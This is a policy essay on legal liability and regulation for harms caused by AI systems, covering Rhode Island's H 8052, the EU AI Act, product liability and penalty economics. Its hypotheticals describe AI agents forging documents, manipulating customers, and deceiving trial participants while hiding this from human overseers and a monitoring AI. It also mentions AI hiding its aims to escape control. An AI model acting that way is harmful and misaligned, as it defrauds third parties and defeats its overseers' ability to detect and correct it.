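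Fraud requires a dishonest state of mind. Since an AI agent may not have one, the bill has the court consider what a person who acted as the agent did, in similar circumstances, would have been thinking. A person who forged the letter would have known it was false, so the court presumes the same of the agent. The developer can rebut this presumption by persuading the judge or jury otherwise, for example by showing that the agent found the letter online and had no sign that it was false. But the developer cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

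The developer has two defences. The first applies if the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. It fails here, because careful travel agents do not forge letters, but it could protect the maker of a self-driving car whose crash a careful human driver would not have avoided. The second covers a "capabilities failure", in which the system does less than its user intended or reasonably expected but does nothing that would be wrongful for a human. If the agent had honestly reported that it could find no room, and the user had missed a business meeting, the developer would owe nothing.

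These defences could make the law more lenient in some cases, because each is an "absolute defense" that also defeats claims under the common law and existing statutes. Ramakrishnan, discussing a different proposal, imagines a model that misidentifies a poisonous mushroom as edible for a user because of an error in a database its developer supplied. If the developer compiled the database carelessly, the user might win a negligence case today. Under H 8052, the developer could argue that a careful human adviser would have trusted the same database.

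Now suppose the user told the agent to forge the letter. The model and the hotel's loss are the same, but the user intended the conduct, so the developer owes nothing under the bill. The hotel has to sue the user for fraud, and bears the loss if the user has disappeared. H 8052 is therefore stricter on a developer whose model forges letters unprompted than on one whose model forges them on request. A supporter of the bill can say that the hotel at least has a wrongdoer to sue in the second case. Still, both models need fixing, and the developer is the company that can fix them.

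The result would be stranger if the travel firm had carelessly told the agent to get the lowest price by any means necessary, and this had led to the forgery. The developer would again owe nothing, and the hotel would have to sue the travel firm for negligently causing a purely financial loss, a kind of claim that usually fails. The hotel could therefore recover its loss if everyone had been careful, but probably not if the travel firm had been careless. A court could avoid this by interpreting "negligence" in the bill to mean only negligence for which the firm would be liable.

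H 8052 would also not help the customers of the two shopping firms. A person who bids 1% above the last price commits no tort or crime, so neither agent does anything wrongful. The bill covers misconduct that emerges in a single system, but not harm that arises when models interact and each system behaves acceptably.

### The 2025 versions

Carson and Senator Victoria Gu had sponsored earlier versions in 2025, and Weil helped design Gu's bill, S 358. Gu said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI" in the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Carson's House version, H 5224, also titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), was much narrower than H 8052.

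| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and models derived from them | Any AI system |
| Who can recover | Only people who were not using the system | Anyone the system injures |
| When the user's or intermediary's role protects the developer | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or negligently caused it |
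| What the two defences defeat | Strict liability only | All liability, including under existing law |

The new wording about users closes a gap that H 5224 would have left. If a user knew that agents sometimes lie and took sensible precautions, the developer could have escaped liability under H 5224 because the user could have anticipated a lie. The user would not have been liable either, because they had taken precautions.

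The size threshold in H 5224 used the same two figures as Illinois SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from some liability. H 8052 has no threshold, but its defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines. As a result, a small developer could not be sure that it had any defence.

None of the three bills has passed. In February 2025, a House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). BillTrack50 lists the same outcome for S 358 in March 2025. H 8052 was also held for further study, on 26 March 2026, and BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) shows no later action.

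### Punitive damages for near misses

If a disaster would bankrupt a company, even strict liability gives the company no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

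In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and conceals this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost of that risk is:

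0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive a hundredth of this, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

Weil acknowledges that this would require a large change in the law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which most victims of AI could not prove. They also dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation, and here the multiple is 200. H 8052 does not provide for punitive damages of this kind.

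The 0.2% would also be very hard to estimate. A jury that settled on 0.02% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion, and nobody has a reliable method for choosing between the two. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates when they decide how strict to be, and have to do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation. But the damages are supposed to influence developers before release, when they can only guess what a future jury will think.

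The proposal also works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that punitive damages can account for harms 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure against if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there are ten. Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal on the forum LessWrong. He wants the damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

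A system that hid its aims until it could escape control might produce no near misses, so punitive damages would help least in the scenario that makes irreversibility so worrying. If near misses look unlikely, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs. Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer who could not persuade an insurer or investors to cover the risk could not deploy the model.

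### Objections from business

In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that H 8052 holds the wrong company responsible. It wrote that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses the model, and that deployers are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use and to monitor the product. The coalition argued that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step.

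The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, takes the opposite view of who has control. It says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. It also says victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

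The travel firm knows that its agent deals with hotels, but it cannot retrain a model that tends to forge letters. By the coalition's own principle, the developer should be responsible for that tendency. The coalition has a better case if the forgery resulted from the travel firm combining the model with other software in an unusual way. H 8052 would make the developer pay even then, unless the travel firm had been careless.

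A developer that sells access to its model can raise its price to cover this risk, or require customers to monitor their agents. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has much less control. TechNet (2026), an association of technology companies, warned that the bill could make such developers liable for uses they did not know about and had no part in.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition missed a stronger objection to H 8052, which would count a start-up as a developer if it fine-tuned a model. In a letter co-signed by TechNet, the coalition (2025) had opposed H 5224 and praised a medical billing start-up founded by two Brown University students, but conceded that it was below the bill's threshold. The coalition mentioned the start-up again in 2026 and still described the bill as covering "certain" models and "non-users", although H 8052 had dropped both limits.

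TechNet called strict liability "unprecedented and inappropriate for AI development", because the law usually reserves it for inherently dangerous activities. Weil compares advanced AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, to which strict liability already applies. The comparison fits a model that might escape human control better than it fits an agent that books hotels. But H 8052 does not depend on this comparison, since a developer would be liable only if its system did something that would be wrongful if a human did it. This resembles the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and it is narrower than the "across-the-board strict liability" that *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises.

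TechNet also claimed that liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety, but this is mostly wrong. A developer that has to pay for every forged letter saves money by preventing forgeries. Under negligence law, the developer avoids liability by taking the precautions a court would demand, and Weil expects courts to demand only established ones. So strict liability gives developers more reason to look for new precautions.

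Ramakrishnan raises a more serious problem with incentives: fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers study these risks. In the hotel case, Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law to give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be fraud if a person did them. The hotel would then have a claim against the developer only if the developer had been careless.

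Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would suppress useful models, because developers would pay for the harm their models do to outsiders without being paid for all the good they do. Weil would subsidise the useful work instead of relaxing liability for the harm. This is reasonable if governments can identify the useful work in advance, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a vaccine.

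TechNet wants to delete the presumption about mental states because, it says, AI systems "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose". Ramakrishnan disagrees and thinks an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has intentions in the sense that matters, whether or not it is conscious. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest avoiding the question by treating how a system operates as evidence about the fault of the people behind it. Under H 8052, the developer would have to pay even if such evidence showed that no one who worked there was at fault.

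TechNet makes a stronger argument when it says that general-purpose models have no clear human standard of care. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about attempts to call a model negligent. No human has a job comparable to that of an assistant that runs an entire smart home. If most doctors use the same model for a diagnosis, comparing its error rate with theirs largely compares the model with itself.

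Finally, TechNet said the bill would create liability that is hard to insure. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that such concerns will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect specialised AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is more worried about the cost to potential victims. Many people already insure themselves against injury, so strict liability would duplicate their cover and raise the total cost of insurance. Strict liability would leave the people it was meant to protect worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than the extra cost.

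### Novel threats and unpredictable harms

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, agrees that existing law can deal with most familiar wrongs. But in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that legislators should focus on capabilities that let people do things that were previously impossible or impractical, rather than on emergent harm. He considers deepfakes a more convincing version of an old problem, which modest changes to existing law can address. An AI system that helps people without scientific training to develop bioweapons is, in his view, a new kind of threat, and so is one that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human guidance.

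Most of Frazier's examples involve malicious people, so this approach would put some third-party misuse ahead of most emergent harm. The hotel fraud would get little attention, because defrauding hotels is not new. Frazier would leave what the essay calls "boring AI", such as scheduling and productivity tools, to existing law, and has also criticised S 358. A supporter of H 8052 can reply that existing law does not protect the hotel. A fraud without a human fraudster is new, and it does not require a major advance in AI capabilities.

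Tran doubts that even the most sophisticated lists of risks and compliance procedures can reliably anticipate emergent harms, because some appear only once people use a system. Systems also change through retraining and use, so a harm that was unlikely at release may become likely later. If Tran is right, pre-release testing will miss some of the harms that most need stricter rules. Making developers pay for these harms will not prevent all of them either, since developers cannot design against a harm they have not imagined. They can still release models more slowly, or limit what agents may do without a person's approval.

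Tran's doubts are therefore a better argument for compensating victims than for expecting strict liability to prevent every harm. Tran describes international schemes that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Another model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear reactor operators strictly liable and required them to buy private insurance, with the federal government covering larger losses. Weil rejects this model for AI, arguing that a cap on what companies pay makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. Tran worries instead that the public would bear the losses of private companies that keep their profits. A fund financed by AI developers would avoid that problem. But if every developer paid the same amount, the one whose model forged letters would have little financial reason to fix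 it.

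## The case for one standard whatever the origin of the harm

Under Rhode Island's H 8052, the hotel's claim against the developer would depend on whether the user had asked for the forged letter. Supporters of a single standard object to making the hotel's rights depend on a conversation it never saw. They want regulators and courts to apply the same rule to what a system did, or was likely to do, regardless of what anyone intended.

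The simplest argument for a single standard is that victims need the same protection whether the harm was deliberate or emergent. If a company's chatbot causes customers to lose money, repaying them takes the same amount whether or not the company intended the harm.

Effects are also easier to observe than motives. Suppose the chatbot company never told anyone to make the bot sound hurt. It set a learning algorithm to raise sales, and the algorithm found that a hurt tone worked. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the company chose this, but anyone with the sales records can see that lonely customers spent more. (Getting the records may be hard, and somebody still has to show that the tone caused the spending.)

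A legal distinction between deliberate and emergent harm would also give companies a reason to dispute which kind a harm was. If emergent harm had the lighter rules, the chatbot company could leave the bot's tone to an algorithm and tell its analysts not to look. If emergent harm had the heavier rules, as in H 8052, a developer would try to show that the user had asked for the forgery or carelessly allowed it. Under a single standard, companies would still dispute whether a harm was significant or foreseeable, but those disputes would at least be about the harm and the precautions against it.

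### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the most important law that mostly works this way. It bans some practices outright, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems such as hiring programs, requires transparency from some others, and leaves most of the rest alone. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have their own chapter.

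Article 5 contains the bans, which the European Union's *Prohibited AI Practices* sets out in full. Nobody may sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- it does so with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
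- they therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it applies whether the result is the system's objective or only its effect.

According to the explanatory recitals in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, a company need not have intended significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. But a regulator may be unable to assume that the company intended to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

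For example, a false rumour might spread that the chatbot company deletes any companion whose owner stops paying, and frightened customers might buy extras they can't afford. The company would have a good excuse, because it did not start the rumour and could not have predicted it, but it would lose that excuse if it heard the rumour and had the bot hint that it was true.

This part of the recital fits awkwardly with the article, which covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to. It makes most sense if it limits companies' responsibility to effects they could have foreseen or controlled, which is close to a negligence standard.

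The word "purposefully" causes another difficulty. An algorithm that learns that a hurt tone is effective has no purpose in the ordinary sense, so the company could argue that the ban doesn't apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took a broader view in its non-binding 2025 guidelines, under which a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to, for example because it learned them from its training data.

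Even on the broad reading, the ban might not cover the invented chatbot company, because $40 a year is hardly a significant harm to one person. A regulator could reply that the first ban also covers harm to a group, and the group lost $400,000. The second ban covers only harm to individuals, and it is unclear whether loneliness is a "specific social or economic situation", since the recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. So a rule that ignores motive can still be lenient on deliberate exploitation if it sets a high threshold for harm.

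### Purpose and misuse

The AI Act often refers to a system's *intended purpose*, which it defines so that regulators can find it in documents. It is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Under the Act, *reasonably foreseeable misuse* can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

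Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and its manual tells managers to read every application themselves. Busy managers will predictably accept the ranking without reading the applications. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company has to assess the risks of that misuse as well as the risks of the use the manual describes. It cannot avoid this duty by writing a narrow manual, and nobody has to show that it expected managers to ignore the instructions.

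"Misuse" in this sense doesn't require a wrongdoer. The reference to other AI systems also covers some harm from interactions between models. But shopping agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so the two shopping firms would not have to carry out this assessment.

*Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, criticises "reasonably foreseeable" as open to many interpretations. It predicts that companies will exploit this, and notes that OpenAI has already argued in court that it was not responsible for a user's self-harm because the user had misused ChatGPT. The criticism is fair, but courts have long had to decide what a careful company should have foreseen, and they would find it at least as hard to decide what a company intended.

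### Misuse and loss of control together

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply the same duties to misuse and emergent harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations. Such a model may pose a *systemic risk*, meaning one that is specific to its advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the many products other companies build on the model.

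The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also secure the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. A single sentence in the recitals mentions risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

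A practical reason to assess these risks together is that the same test can apply to both. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network is relevant to the risk that criminals will use it to break in and to the risk that it will break in on its own. The safeguards differ more than the tests do. For example, training a model to refuse hackers' requests does little to stop an agent from hacking something on its own while doing a legitimate task.

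The code has limited legal force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a developer complies. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Enforcement has only just begun. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to demand information from these developers and to fine them, and it sent its first requests about three weeks later. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly received requests.

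### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It delayed some duties and added two bans:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
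| Ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Companies that already had generative AI systems on the market also got until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated. The amendments did not delay the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which have applied since February 2025. But the provider of the hiring program does not yet have to assess foreseeable misuse.

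The new bans apply different standards to providers and deployers. A provider breaks them if it intends its system to make the forbidden material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material.

Suppose a company sells a general photo editor, and teenagers find that it can make nude images from photos of their classmates. The company did not intend this, so it would not break the Texas act, which requires "sole intent". It would break the European ban if it could have foreseen this use and had no adequate filter. An advertising agency that used the editor to brighten product photos would do nothing wrong, even if the editor once produced a nude by accident.

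This difference between the parties is sensible, because the provider can add a filter and the agency usually can't. But it means the Act's newest bans make purpose decisive for only one of them.

### Whether the difference returns through the fines

The fines in the Act depend on which rule a company broke. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For breaking the duty to mark AI output, it is €15 million or 3%. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000 for a banned practice.

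| Rule | What a regulator must show | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation ban | An objective or an effect, and significant or likely harm | €35 million or 7% |
| Sexual image bans, for providers | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% |
| Sexual image bans, for deployers | Purpose | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties for high-risk systems | A breach of the duty | €15 million or 3% |
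| Duties for models with systemic risk | An intentional or negligent breach | €15 million or 3% |

Formally, the higher maximum fine depends on the practice, whatever the motive, so a company whose algorithm learned to manipulate people faces the same 7% maximum as one that planned the manipulation. However, most of the banned practices are things a company or government decides to do, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, so deliberate conduct will probably attract most of the largest fines.

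The Act's maximum fines can look odd. If a developer with a turnover of €50 billion negligently fails to assess whether people could lose control of its model, and the model then causes a disaster, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the same company sold a manipulative chatbot, the maximum would be €3.5 billion. People who want the strictest rules on emergent harm would reverse these figures.

The Act also tells national authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set the amount of a fine. For general-purpose models, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds intent or negligence. The Act therefore places fairly uniform requirements on companies but punishes them less uniformly. Supporters of one standard can accept this if they mainly want to protect victims, but it weakens the claim that regulators never need to investigate motives.

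### Harms the Act covers poorly

A standard that ignores the origin of harm can still leave out many harms. The Elcano analysis checked the Act against nine risks from malicious use of AI and found that it extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partially or indirectly covers four others: disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyberattacks. It barely covers the remaining four: biological and chemical weapons, AI agents deliberately released with destructive goals, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power.

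Elcano wrote this before the new bans, which improve the coverage of abusive content. Its verdict on biological weapons also seems harsh, since the Code of Practice names them, although the code is voluntary. Much of the unevenness is deliberate, because fraud and bioterrorism were already crimes and legislators did not want to ban them twice. The Act also does not regulate people who use AI privately, so a lone fraudster is subject to criminal law but not to the AI Act.

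*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), identifies a different gap in the law. Harm can build up from many lawful acts, none of which injures an identifiable person very much. One recommendation from an app is harmless, but millions that push people towards the same behaviour may not be. The board argues that such harms fall between legal categories, because the manipulation bans target identifiable practices, product safety law covers concrete and attributable injuries, and the EU's law on online platforms concentrates on illegal content and procedure.

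Critch and Russell's hypothetical email assistant, which taught a population to keep secrets and take offence, would fall into this gap, and the chatbot company might too if a court looked at each $40 separately. The board wants regulators to apply the manipulation bans consistently and to specify how large platforms should assess their influence on behaviour. It does not propose new laws. It acknowledges that researchers have little systematic evidence about the effects on trade, which is the board's own area of responsibility.

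### Compensation without proof of intent

Fines do not compensate victims, who have to rely on other laws. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

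Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and the effect of other products that people will foreseeably use with it. Under a recital, manufacturers who design products that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so emergent behaviour is not in itself an excuse.

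A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, a company can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence is most likely to apply to the least foreseeable emergent harms.

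The directive also covers only some losses. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional property and data. A lonely customer who became clinically depressed could sue the chatbot company. Customers who lost only $40 could not claim, whether they bought from the chatbot company or the shopping firms, and a European hotel that lost money because of a forged letter could not claim either.

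The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue under national laws that require fault. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes its two main elements as a right to evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage and a presumption that the provider's fault caused the system's harmful output.

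If a hiring program rejects a woman because of her sex, the Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss of the job. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, she could have asked a court to order disclosure of the program's records. If they showed that the provider had carelessly skipped its checks for bias, the court could have presumed that this caused the rejection unless the provider proved otherwise. National law would still have determined which losses she could recover. The proposal would not have created strict liability, so it would not have helped someone harmed by a company that had taken full care.

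### The calls to revive the directive

On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and that its manufacturer has to pay. Van Sparrentak wants an act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

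The Product Liability Directive already treats AI systems much like chargers, so the comparison with chargers is weaker than it sounds. The demand about testing concerns a more serious gap. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026. The directive covers products on the market and compensates individuals, so it does little for a company harmed by a model still in testing.

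Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued earlier that fines may punish a violation without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system decides by itself.

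Benifei has the stronger argument in this exchange on financial loss and discrimination. But reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would not satisfy people who want one standard for every harm, since victims would still have to identify somebody's fault.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's legislature set a single standard of care in its 2024 AI law, which Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. As passed, the law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined discrimination to include unlawful differences in outcomes as well as in treatment.

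If a hiring program rejected women twice as often as men, a Texas court would look for evidence that the employer meant to discriminate. Under the Colorado text, the state's attorney general could ask whether the employer had taken reasonable care to find and prevent such a gap. An employer that planned the gap or never checked for one would fail this test. A careful employer would not be liable for a gap that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

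The legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026 to give itself time to reconsider the text. The 2024 version is therefore a useful example of how to write such a duty, but it provides no evidence of how well the duty works.

### Two refinements

Kretschmer and colleagues would keep liability at the centre of AI law but divide it according to where the problem came from. They are concerned with problems in the data a system receives. They distinguish *exogenous* sources of harm, which are independent of what the provider or users do, from *endogenous* sources, such as people who game the system. They also distinguish systems a company deploys once from those it keeps updating.

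| Source of the data problem | System deployed once | System continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Endogenous | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park has to bear the loss. But with a chatbot that learns from its users, the developer and the deployer can both reduce the risk that someone feeds it biased data, so both should be liable.

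This distinction determines who pays, but not how strict the rule should be. It also differs from the distinction between deliberate exploitation and emergent harm, since a cheating driver and a company that cheats its own customers both count as endogenous. The hotel agent's tendency to forge letters fits nowhere in the table if it came from the model's training rather than from bad data. The table is most useful for third-party misuse, where a developer and a deployer might otherwise blame each other.

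Another refinement is to use different tools for the two kinds of harm but treat both with equal severity. Wang and colleagues make a related argument about different kinds of AI. A hiring program has one task, so regulators can test its performance and fairness. A general-purpose model has no single task, and rules for the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts instead, and examining the whole chain of events behind a harm, including the parts that don't involve AI.

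In the invented cases, this would mean giving regulators power to demand the chatbot company's internal records and protecting employees who report the scheme. Neither measure would help much with the shopping agents, which a regulator would need to test together and monitor for unusual prices. Customers in both cases would still have the same right to a refund.

Equal punishment is harder to justify. A shopping firm that tested its agent carefully and fixed it after the first complaint does not deserve the same fine as the chatbot company. Legislators could set the same maximum fine for both and let the amount depend on what each company knew and did.

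## What penalties and safety duties achieve against each kind of harm

A fine prevents harm only if companies expect it and act differently because of it. Supporters of stricter rules on deliberate exploitation think fines work this way mainly when a company chose to do harm. The economics of law enforcement only partly supports this view. Although nobody at the two shopping firms chose to overcharge customers, the firms chose how thoroughly to test their agents and how widely to use them, and the prospect of paying for mistakes can change those choices. According to the economic theory, deterrence fails mainly when nobody catches the company or it cannot pay.

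The modern theory of penalties starts with Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. This is probably more accurate for a company with a finance department than for most burglars.

### Harms that may go undetected

Suppose a company adds a feature to its chatbot that earns $8 million and costs customers $20 million. Outsiders discover such features one time in five. If courts order the company only to compensate its customers, it expects to pay:

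0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

The company still expects to make $4 million, so it goes ahead. To make it face the full cost of the harm, courts have to set damages so that the expected payment equals the harm:

probability of detection × damages = harm

damages = harm ÷ probability of detection = $20 million ÷ 0.2 = $100 million

The first $20 million compensates customers and the other $80 million is punitive damages. The company now expects to pay $20 million in damages over a feature that earns $8 million, so it drops the feature.

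The multiplier in this formula depends on the injurer's chance of escaping liability, not on intent. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if that chance was significant. Calandrillo (2012) argues that this applies even if the injurer escaped by luck, and that there is no economic reason to require intentional or reprehensible conduct. If only one in ten overcharged shoppers noticed and claimed, the shopping firms would have to pay ten times each claim, even though nobody there had planned or hidden anything.

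Deliberate exploitation still tends to require a larger multiplier, because people who know they are doing harm have a reason to hide it. *New Light on Punitive Damages* (Regulation, 1986) makes this argument about harms that are both deliberate and concealed. The penalty for a company that exploits its customers openly would need no multiplier.

Damages of just over $40 million would make the feature unprofitable, but only if the court measures the company's gain accurately. If the court puts the gain at $7 million instead of $8 million, it will award $35 million, and the company will still come out ahead. Damages based on harm, which come to $100 million here, leave more room for error. If the court puts the harm at $15 million instead of $20 million, the company expects to pay $15 million, which is more than its $8 million gain, so it still drops the feature. Polinsky and Shavell show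 that this advantage holds under both negligence and strict liability.

Another economic argument does depend on intent. *An Economic Theory of Intentional Torts* (Posner and Landes, 1981) argues that avoiding an intentional wrong saves effort, since attacking your neighbour takes more effort than leaving them alone. *Intent in Tort Law* (Hylton, 2010) recounts Dorsey Ellis's objection that the wrongdoer also gives up whatever they hoped to gain. Removing the chatbot feature may take an afternoon, but it costs the company $8 million in revenue. Ellis's objection does not make the feature acceptable, because customers lose $20 million, but it does show that a company may have a strong reason to continue even when it can stop at will.

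American law limits the multiplier. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of punitive damages at ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The ratio needed for the chatbot feature is four to one, but it would be nineteen to one if outsiders caught such features only one time in twenty. In maritime cases, the court set a limit of one to one. Hersch and Viscusi's *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises this limit as lacking a sound scientific basis. Under it, the company would pay at most $40 million, or $8 million on average, which is the same amount the feature earns.

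Punitive damages may also fail to punish the employees who did wrong. Polinsky and Shavell warn that when a corporation pays, its shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead.

Regulators could try to catch more companies instead. If outsiders discovered half of these features, ordinary compensation would cost the company $10 million on average, and the feature would lose money even without punitive damages. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that investing in monitoring and detection may do more than raising penalties, because certainty of punishment deters far more than severity. The paper relies on research about crime, though, and it is unclear how far those findings apply to AI companies. Becker had earlier noted a common belief among people with judicial experience that certainty deters criminals more than severity, but he found no prominent theory that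 explained it.

### Harms too large to pay for

Now suppose that a developer runs an AI agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident that nobody wants. Better monitoring would cost $2 million a year and reduce the chance to 1%. The expected benefit to society is:

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year

The monitoring is clearly worth buying. But the developer has only $100 million in assets, and it can't lose more than that. Its own expected saving is:

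0.01 × $100 million = $1 million a year

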